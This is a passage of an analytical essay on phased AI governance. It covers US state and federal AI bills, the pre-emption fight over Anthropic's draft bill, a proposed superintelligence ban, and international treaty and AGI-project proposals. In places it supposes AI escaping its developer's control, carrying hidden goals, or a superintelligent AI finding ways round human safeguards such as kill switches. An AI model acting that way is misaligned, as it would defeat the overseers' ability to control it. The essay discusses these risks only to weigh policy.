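Other assumptions limit what the result shows about real laws. Each player knows the other's costs, and penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rules. The specialist can only add to the developer's safety work, whereas adapting a real AI model can undo some of it. Most importantly, rules that bind only the developer never backfire in the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, and they mostly require disclosure instead of a minimum level of safety, so the model gives little reason to oppose them. It gives more reason to oppose a law that sets low safety standards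 for hospitals or banks that use AI and none for the companies that supply it.

The model also has no later round in which the regulator could tighten the rules, so it does not show whether weak rules lead to strong ones. But it does suggest one reason companies might accept strong rules. In the last row of the table, both players earn more than they would without regulation. They could not reach this result through promises alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better by adding less. The rule assures each of them that the other will invest.

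### When federal law overrides state law

A weak federal law could block stronger rules more directly through pre-emption, which means cancelling state laws and preventing states from passing new ones. A federal law can be a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which overrides stronger ones as well.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This concern is reasonable. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150. But most of these concern matters such as deepfakes and biased decisions, and the few state laws on catastrophic risk have much in common.

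A weak federal law that acts as a ceiling, stopping the states from acting themselves, removes one of the two routes to stronger rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that Congress has a 30% chance of passing a strong law within five years, that the states have a 40% chance of achieving much the same thing, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 58%. The weak law would have to raise the chance of a strong federal law from 30% to 58% just to make up for the loss of the state route.

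A ceiling may do more harm than it appears to, because the two routes are connected. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, says new state laws are putting pressure on Congress to act. Companies that dislike having several sets of state rules have a reason to accept a federal law. If they get a ceiling in exchange for accepting a weak law, reformers have much less to offer them for a strong one.

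One compromise is to make the ceiling temporary. The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of the House circulated in June 2026, would have overridden state rules for three years. In principle, this gives reformers another chance to bargain, because state powers return unless Congress acts. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. If the next five years are decisive, a three-year override would also cover most of them.

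The state route also has obstacles. In 2026, a Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill about as modest as SB 53. It passed a House committee without opposition, but the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Resistance to a weak law can be a sign that opponents expect it to lead to a strong one, but the White House's opposition is weak evidence of this because the Trump administration objects to state regulation of AI in general.

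### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to test them, disclose the results and have independent evaluators assess them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

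Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with Anthropic's draft. Both bills require outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards and licences for them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete for business by being lenient. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better rules on security and on the use of AI to automate AI research.

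The difference that matters most for choosing between Q and S is how the rules could change after each bill passed. The FRONTIER Act would let officials write new rules as the technology changed. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the states also excluded, only another act of Congress could strengthen it.

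Anthropic defended the draft on its merits. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. So Anthropic has described a first step without committing to any particular R. On this account the draft is closer to S than to Q, because it offers some benefits now but no clear way of getting further.

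Its critics disagree about whether it is better than P at all. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would take powers from state courts and give the federal government very little in return. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi, and doubted that the draft bill would make anyone safer than doing nothing.

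Anthropic had proposed a good test in June, when it said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's policy framework. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, argued that the draft fails this test and that parts of it are weaker than existing state laws. If Bores is right, Anthropic's own standard is a reason to reject the override.

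There is, however, a serious argument for limiting the government's powers. Bullock points out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a power to shut down models. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon banned it in February and the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. So whether a strong law is a good R depends on who can use it and what courts can do about misuse. This worry supports limits on federal officials, but it is hard to see how it supports preventing California from passing stricter audit rules.

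Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act as a floor. The outline she published on 19 November would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, but a week later there was still no bill text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. For Democrats who want a floor, this version is Q, and R is whatever stricter rules the states and later Congresses add.

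On paper, the floor is better than Anthropic's draft both now and later, so choosing it would not mean accepting something worse for the sake of R. But it would be hard to pass. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto by President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself.

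Reformers therefore have to decide whether to take a weak law from the outgoing Republican Congress or wait for a better one. Waiting looks sensible for those who want stronger rules, because their position improves in January and existing state laws remain in force in the meantime. But waiting could go wrong, because Congress may spend 2027 arguing, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive that year. AP reported on 4 December that legislators had not agreed on the main contents of a federal law or on whether it should override state law.

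### A ban, or a narrower ban first

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. According to their summary, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a way of reviewing models, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

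The pause is an intermediate institution within the bill. Most interim arrangements in AI policy let companies carry on while officials deliberate, but under this bill development would remain paused if the agency never wrote its rules. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to help the agency finish quickly, although they would also press it to make the rules lenient.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, saying in a November interview that it might win some Republican support. Here Q is the narrower ban and R is the full one. Q could be valuable even if it never led to R, because self-improving AI may be the fastest way to superintelligence. Q would also give its supporters more time to argue for R, which makes a slow sequence of reforms less risky.

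The weak point of the narrower ban is its definition of recursive self-improvement. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the full bill, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill never defines the term. The bill does forbid any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. A ban in those words would cover much of what leading AI companies already do, so it would hardly be a smaller step than R and would probably meet just as much resistance.

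A workable narrow ban would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, and regulators would need to know how far each company had automated its research. They could learn this from the disclosures and audits Trahan has proposed. Disclosure could then plausibly lead to a narrow ban, and the narrow ban to a broader one. Each step would provide something the next one needs, which is a better reason to expect progress than the hope that legislators will get used to regulating.

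But a ban would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Moving from disclosure to a full ban therefore seems unlikely in the next two years, unless another incident changes the politics.

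### Company safety frameworks

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them, and these frameworks have served as precedents. CSIS found that the modest state bills that became law mostly followed existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A rule is easier to pass when companies have shown that they can comply with it. But company practice also seems to limit what legislators can require. Legislators easily agreed on published frameworks, which companies already had, but struggled over independent audits, which companies resisted.

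Frameworks can also substitute for law. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP describes it as open to later regulation but focused mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. If such promises satisfy legislators, companies can make them to avoid a law and weaken them later when competition gets harder. Their record so far is patchy. A 2025 Future of Life Institute assessment, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for capabilities that could help with large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

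A law can make voluntary commitments harder to abandon by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. But a company that could be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would reduce this problem, as would auditors who could report that a company had quietly lowered its standards.

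## International AI agreements and projects in stages

A strict American law would not stop AI developers in other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. People who fear superintelligence therefore tend to want international control. Strong control is not achievable today, so several proposals start with something weaker.

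### A worldwide halt that begins with transparency

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and at first they would be the only members of its governing council. It has three main controls:

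- **Training.** Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit would allow.
- **Chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access.
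- **Research.** Members would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Members would respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes, even against countries outside the agreement. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips.

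Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for this. An appendix describes how governments might work up to it, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
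2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

The first three stages are Q and the halt is R. Q helps make R reachable partly for practical reasons, since governments cannot verify a limit on training until they know where the chips are and have practised inspecting them. But tracking chips does not make anyone want a halt. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take larger steps as political will grows, and it could grow for reasons largely unrelated to the earlier stages, such as a frightening accident. The continuation probability therefore depends heavily on events outside the sequence.

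The early stages require little sacrifice. The US government could exchange reports with China and also adopt strict licensing at home, so it would not have to give up S. It would face a harder choice if China demanded something in return, such as an end to American controls on chip exports.

The halt is also an intermediate institution, because it is meant to end once people can build superintelligence safely. But it has no expiry date, and every council member would have to agree to amend it, so either the United States or China could probably keep it in place long after it was needed. People would then go without the medicines and other benefits that more advanced AI might bring. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should still prefer a halt that continues by default to one that lapses by default.

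### From national rules to an allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a longer sequence with four institutions:

- **National rules.** Companies would notify their government before training the most advanced ("frontier") models. Later they might need its approval to train or release them, and auditors would inspect large data centres.
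- **An International AI Agency.** This would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set common safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would restrict trade. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
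- **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI together. They would start with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

Belfield says building all this may take years or decades, but expects each institution to create pressure for the next. Companies do not want to give a dozen regulators the same information in a dozen formats. Governments with strict rules do not want other countries to undercut them, and countries that need chips have a reason to join. The IAEA also began modestly, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now carries out intrusive inspections, and 92% of UN members belong to it.

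These pressures are more definite than a hope for greater political will, but not all of them lead towards R. A government that fears being undercut can weaken its own rules instead of persuading others to strengthen theirs, and companies that want a single standard will usually prefer a lenient one.

Access to chips is a strong incentive only while countries cannot get them elsewhere. Belfield considers smuggling relatively insignificant, but Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Export controls also encourage substitutes. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre chip market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that this had helped its competitors attract customers and developers. If allies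 withhold chips for the ten years they spend building the agency, China may no longer need the chips by the time the allies offer them in a bargain.

Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of US allies, without China. The closest option to an S is an agency that includes China from the start but demands less of its members. It might reduce the rivalry sooner, but China could then block the stricter standards that R requires.

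### An American-led project on interim terms

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of governments together build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose members accepted American dominance under interim agreements and later renegotiated them.

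The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

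Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone because it would hold more than half of the votes. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, but it could pass one only with the support of five other founders.

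Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty would let others train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations only with the project's approval and under checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose access to all AI-related trade.

#### Why accept unequal terms?

MacAskill argues that the United States would not join on equal terms, and that otherwise it or its companies would probably control AGI without allies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. This would secure most of the benefits of an international project while leaving daily management to the Americans.

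A small group can also agree quickly, as Intelsat's founders did. Permanent terms may be easier to design later, when people understand AGI better and can use it for advice. The treaty would therefore be interim, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

These arguments are reasonable for the other founders, who would get more influence than they have now, but weaker for everyone else. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and most people would have no say in whether to accept the interim terms.

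P is private competition with few rules, Q is the interim project, and R is a fairer permanent arrangement. The most plausible S is private development under good regulation, which would concentrate power less than the project would. MacAskill tentatively prefers the project even to S, partly because a monopoly would have time to slow down when AI became dangerous. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise do, so it would speed up AI now to slow it down later. If its members then refused to slow down, the world would get AGI sooner and gain no extra time to make it safe.

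### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues for a less ambitious arrangement, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and investors worldwide could buy their shares. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them.

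Bostrom claims that this model would be more feasible than a project like Intelsat because it is close to what already exists. Governments could start immediately, without a treaty or huge public spending, and AI companies would be less likely to resist. Rival countries that owned shares would have a little less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. Bostrom does not claim much confidence in the model and presents it as an option to compare with others.

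Open investment would also spread control more widely than a project run by the US government alone. Bostrom measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project that all Americans controlled equally would score about 0.96, while worldwide share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This counts against nationalisation, but it does not show that open investment would be fairer than MacAskill's project, which reserves some shares for nearly every country. People too poor to invest would have a say only if governments or charities bought shares for them.

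Open investment is also an intermediate institution. Bostrom intends it for the period before full superintelligence, after which governance may have to change fundamentally. But the route to R is vague. He hopes that shared profits will reduce conflict and that by then leaders will see more clearly what they need, perhaps with advice from superintelligent AI.

The promises that would attract investors to the model could also make it permanent. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments ways to switch off the American ones if the US government seizes the company. If R required taking control away from shareholders, these protections would obstruct it. A treaty that regulated the companies but left them privately owned would be much easier to add later, and Bostrom expects that international rules could develop gradually in this way.

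The table compares the four proposals. They do not use Gilabert's letters, so the row for S gives the closest rival in each case.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | MacAskill | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | US–Chinese rivalry without shared limits | Early national rules and chip export controls | Private competition with few rules | Companies with some foreign investors |
| Q | Declarations, reports and tests of verification | Stronger national rules and an agency of allies | A US-led project on interim terms | Widely owned companies that are hard to nationalise |
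| R | A verified worldwide halt | An agency backed by chip controls, and an allied project | Fairer permanent terms | New governance for superintelligence, not yet designed |
| S | Strict national licensing | A weaker agency that includes China | Well-regulated private companies | A US government project with tighter security |
| Route from Q to R | Practice at verification, and growing alarm | Pressure for common standards, and access to chips | A promise to renegotiate | Less conflict, and better advice later |
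| Main danger of stopping at Q | Secret or unrestricted training | A race with China | Lasting US control of AGI | Companies that race, or one that becomes too powerful |

### The dangers of stopping halfway

#### A race with excluded countries

An alliance without China may make its members safer without ending the race. If the allies add safety checks that take six months and China is six months behind, they will lose their lead. They may then drop the checks, or try to hold China back in ways that make it less willing to join later.

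MacAskill tries to avoid this by offering outsiders shares, cheap access to AI and promises to respect their sovereignty. China could also join as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. But the United States would keep a majority for as long as the interim terms lasted, and China has little reason to stop its own research in exchange for promises it could not enforce.

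#### False assurance

In the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, governments would report their own data centres before inspectors could check thoroughly for hidden ones. Even reports that look honest might then reassure people too much, because a small percentage of a country's chips can still be far too many to leave hidden. Suppose a country has chips equal to a million H100s and reports 99% of them. On Scher and colleagues' figures, the 10,000 missing chips could carry out a training run at the proposed legal limit in just over a day.

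Early reports are still worth accepting because they would help inspectors learn what to look for, but they are not a reason to relax other precautions. A government that stopped gathering intelligence on foreign data centres after receiving its first yearly report could end up less safe than before.

#### AI that outruns the schedule

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations five years from now could match one that would take about 240 times as many today. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection, so an allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to less than one after three years.

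This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. But research continues during the earlier stages, so each year those stages last makes the final agreement harder to verify. If developers had already trained an AI that could do most AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

Belfield's nuclear precedent suggests that progress could be slow. The IAEA agreed its standard arrangements for inspections more than a decade after its founding. That was acceptable for reactors that took years to build, but a similar delay could cause a plan for controlling AI to fail. Governments could save time by developing verification methods before they agree on any limits, and most of that work does not require them to trust each other.

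### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Power is the most serious concern about MacAskill's project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world, even if nobody planned this. The argument has three steps:

- The project's board decides what the AI is supposed to do, and has the final word when its instructions are unclear.
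- AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, far ahead of everyone else.
- The project can then disarm its rivals, run most of the economy and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It might give power back, but that would be its own choice.

The second step is the most doubtful. Progress might slow, competitors might catch up, or the project might still depend on foreign suppliers. Forethought considers the scenario possible and worth preparing for, but does not predict it. A private company is less likely to end up in this position, because its government could see what was happening and take it over.

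If the scenario is possible, who is on the board matters a great deal. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a reason for including several countries. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four want to is only 0.16%.

This calculation assumes that the four leaders' chances are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis or political movement that would push all of them towards authoritarianism together, the risk would be about thirty times higher. The calculation also applies only to decisions that several countries have to approve. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could make most decisions alone, and a president might do a lot of damage without needing a two-thirds vote.

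Two commenters on the essay doubted that democratic governments would remain trustworthy with so much at stake. One argued that factions in every member country would fight to control the project, so that a single political movement might capture it. The other thought officials would use the AI to benefit themselves, and preferred to train it on many people's computers. That would make the AI harder to seize, but it would also make a dangerous training run much harder to stop.

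### Would the leader keep a promise to renegotiate?

Forethought proposes to address the danger of world government by making the first arrangement explicitly temporary. This worked for Intelsat largely because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas an American lead in AGI might grow. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive advantage.

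A promise is more credible if breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States values its interim position at 100 and its position after renegotiation at 80. Its partners must then be able to impose a loss of more than 20 to make keeping the promise the better option. Before AGI they may well be able to, because the United States needs Dutch machines and other foreign suppliers to get advanced chips, and losing them might mean a loss of 50. After AGI, the project might design replacements within months, and losing the suppliers might then mean a loss of only 5.

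Under the draft treaty, however, the definitive terms could come as late as five years after AGI, when the partners might have no leverage left. It also does not say what happens if members miss the deadline. Amendments need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block any change and keep its 52% share.

MacAskill proposes technical safeguards to make up for this. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make a sudden takeover harder, but only if they still worked when someone attempted one. American officials might disable the switches in data centres on their own territory, or copy a model while it was unlocked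 for use. A superintelligent AI might also find ways round safeguards that people had designed.

Bostrom gives a discouraging precedent. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements on atomic research, including a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. In 1946, once the bomb existed, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

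Bostrom concludes that foreign partners may be safer as shareholders than as parties to a treaty, since the US Constitution protects private property and Congress can override a treaty with a later law. This is true in normal times, but the Constitution also lets the government take property if it pays fair compensation, so it protects investors' money better than their share of control. Compensation would do little for foreign governments that want a say over superintelligence.

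It would be better to renegotiate earlier. Another proposal in Forethought's series is for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI passes agreed thresholds of ability, and to invite other countries to draft treaties. Talks could then begin while those countries still had something to bargain with. But a month is very short, given that Intelsat's members took over two years to agree on their definitive text. The founders could also write the later terms into the first treaty, for example by having the American share fall to 40% at a certain threshold unless members voted otherwise. That would remove the need for a new agreement, but somebody would still have to make the United States comply.

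Since the promise is so uncertain, countries considering the project should give R a low continuation probability and ask whether they could accept the interim terms permanently. They should also bargain hardest over those terms, because their bargaining position may never be stronger. For instance, the founders other than the United States might accept a smaller share of the profits in exchange for a veto over military uses.

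### What exists in 2026

No international body yet has the powers set out in these proposals. The foundations of Belfield's sequence were in place by 2024: early national rules, a network of government AI safety institutes, regular AI summits and American-led controls on chip exports. The United States and China also agreed that year to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons.

The most notable new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and describes it as outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António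 Guterres attended the signing. Reports of the event do not name any of MacAskill's nine founders as members.

The organisation's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes President Xi Jinping calling the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South". Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. None of these reports mentions limits on training AI models or inspections of data centres, so the organisation resembles a forum for cooperation more than the agency Belfield has in mind.

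The Chinese-led organisation could still become a useful Q. It may give developing countries more influence than the little they would have in MacAskill's project. If it developed safety standards that China accepted, American negotiators could build on them. But it could also make two rival blocs more likely, because countries that already belong to it may see less reason to join an American-led organisation. The Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat stayed small partly because Soviet satellite technology lagged behind, but China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites.

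A worldwide halt seems unlikely while President Trump is encouraging superintelligence. The first stage that Scher and colleagues describe requires much less. Two governments that want to build superintelligence could still agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals.

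## An intermediate society with no fixed destination

Most plans for governing AI in stages describe the final stage at least roughly. Bostrom's leaves it open because he expects people to understand superintelligence better by the time they need new institutions for it. MacAskill (2026) applies the same idea to society as a whole in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. R is then unknown, and people value Q because it keeps many good futures open and helps them choose well among them.

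### What viatopia would be like

MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but can tell that a good education will help. The essay's provisional list of features has two parts:

- **Things that help a society whatever it is aiming for.** These include wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The model is Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever else they want.
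- **Conditions that help a society choose well.** Many futures remain possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments tend to win. Decisions give people as much as possible of what they value, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

An earlier sketch by MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, added that many different moral views should be able to flourish.

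Utopian planners, by contrast, pick a final form of society and aim for it. MacAskill thinks they have a bad record, and that any utopia we designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended. MacAskill objects that this gives them no way to rank the many large problems that superintelligence would raise at once. They could not say, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down until governments can coordinate better. Someone aiming for viatopia might accept a loss to see further, which neither kind of agent in the 2026 simulation could do.

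A footnote to the essay defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An "outcome" is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks that no future can be near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about can count the seizure against that future.

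This definition is looser than "on track" suggests. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, if extinction is worth zero. MacAskill offers an alternative for people who doubt that anyone can measure value so precisely. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This seems closer to what most people would want, and the society in the example would not meet it.

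### The long reflection

Viatopia generalises the *long reflection*, an older proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea, including one in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compares this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison is roughly right if humanity lasts a billion years, since 10,000 years is then the same fraction as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career. But 10,000 years is about 400 generations, so most of the people reflecting would not live to benefit, as someone choosing a career does.

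The economist Robin Hanson (2021) called the long reflection "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Ord has since objected, in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that Hanson attacks a straw man, because the proposal would delay only radical choices and not all new technology.

Ord and MacAskill now differ over timing. Ord meant the reflection to come before superintelligence and ideally to last thousands of years. MacAskill's viatopia comes after superintelligence and might be brief, because AI could do so much of the thinking. The order matters because building superintelligence may be the choice that closes most options. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that people are not ready to build it because they are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status, and that they would need a long time to correct these flaws. Tristan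 Katz, commenting on MacAskill's essay, similarly thought the priority should be delaying superintelligence until it is safe.

MacAskill is more doubtful about delay. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said the campaigns for a pause that he had seen seemed counterproductive. He preferred less demanding measures that governments are more likely to adopt, such as making AI companies prove that their models have no hidden goals. His objection is a reason to campaign for something else, but it does not show that a good viatopia could still begin after superintelligence exists.

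### What is it worth to keep three successors open?

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a year is worth 40 under Q and 60 under S, and that people care about the next 50 years. S lasts the whole time. Q lasts ten years, after which people can move to any of three successors, A, B or C. One of these is worth 100 a year and the other two only 40, but nobody can tell yet which is best. If people at Q eventually choose the best one with probability j, then:

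EV(Q) = 10 × 40 + 40 × [100j + 40(1 − j)] = 2,000 + 2,400j

S is worth 3,000, so Q is better if j is above about 0.42. The break-even point is the same as before, but j now measures how well people choose instead of whether they take a known step. If they chose at random, j would be a third and Q would be worth 2,800. Having three options is not enough to make Q better, so people must also learn something during the interim.

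Suppose they would recognise the best successor 70% of the time if it were still available. The table shows how much Q is worth if some of the successors are no longer available.

| Successors still open | Expected value of Q |
|---|---|
| A only | 2,800 |
| A and B | 3,120 |
| A, B and C | 3,680 |

Keeping C open is worth 560, more than the total value of the ten interim years. This kind of argument needs care because it can easily justify very large sacrifices.

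The options are valuable only because the successors differ so much. If A, B and C were all worth about 100, people would have little reason to reflect before choosing one. MacAskill calls the corresponding view of the real future "easy eutopia". On this view, a society that got rid of poverty, disease and dictatorship would already be nearly as good as possible. He told 80,000 Hours that if this were true, viatopia would not be very interesting, because we would probably reach it anyway. He rejects the view because he thinks the best futures are much better than merely pleasant ones.

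#### Bad options

A society open enough to reach A, B or C may also be open to something terrible, so the advice to keep as many options open as possible is sound only if it means good options. Suppose people at Q might fall into a tyranny worth −200 a year, while S carries no such risk. Q is then worse than S once the chance of tyranny passes about 6%, even with all three successors available. If the founders could rule out tyranny only by also ruling out C, they should do so once the chance passes about 5%.

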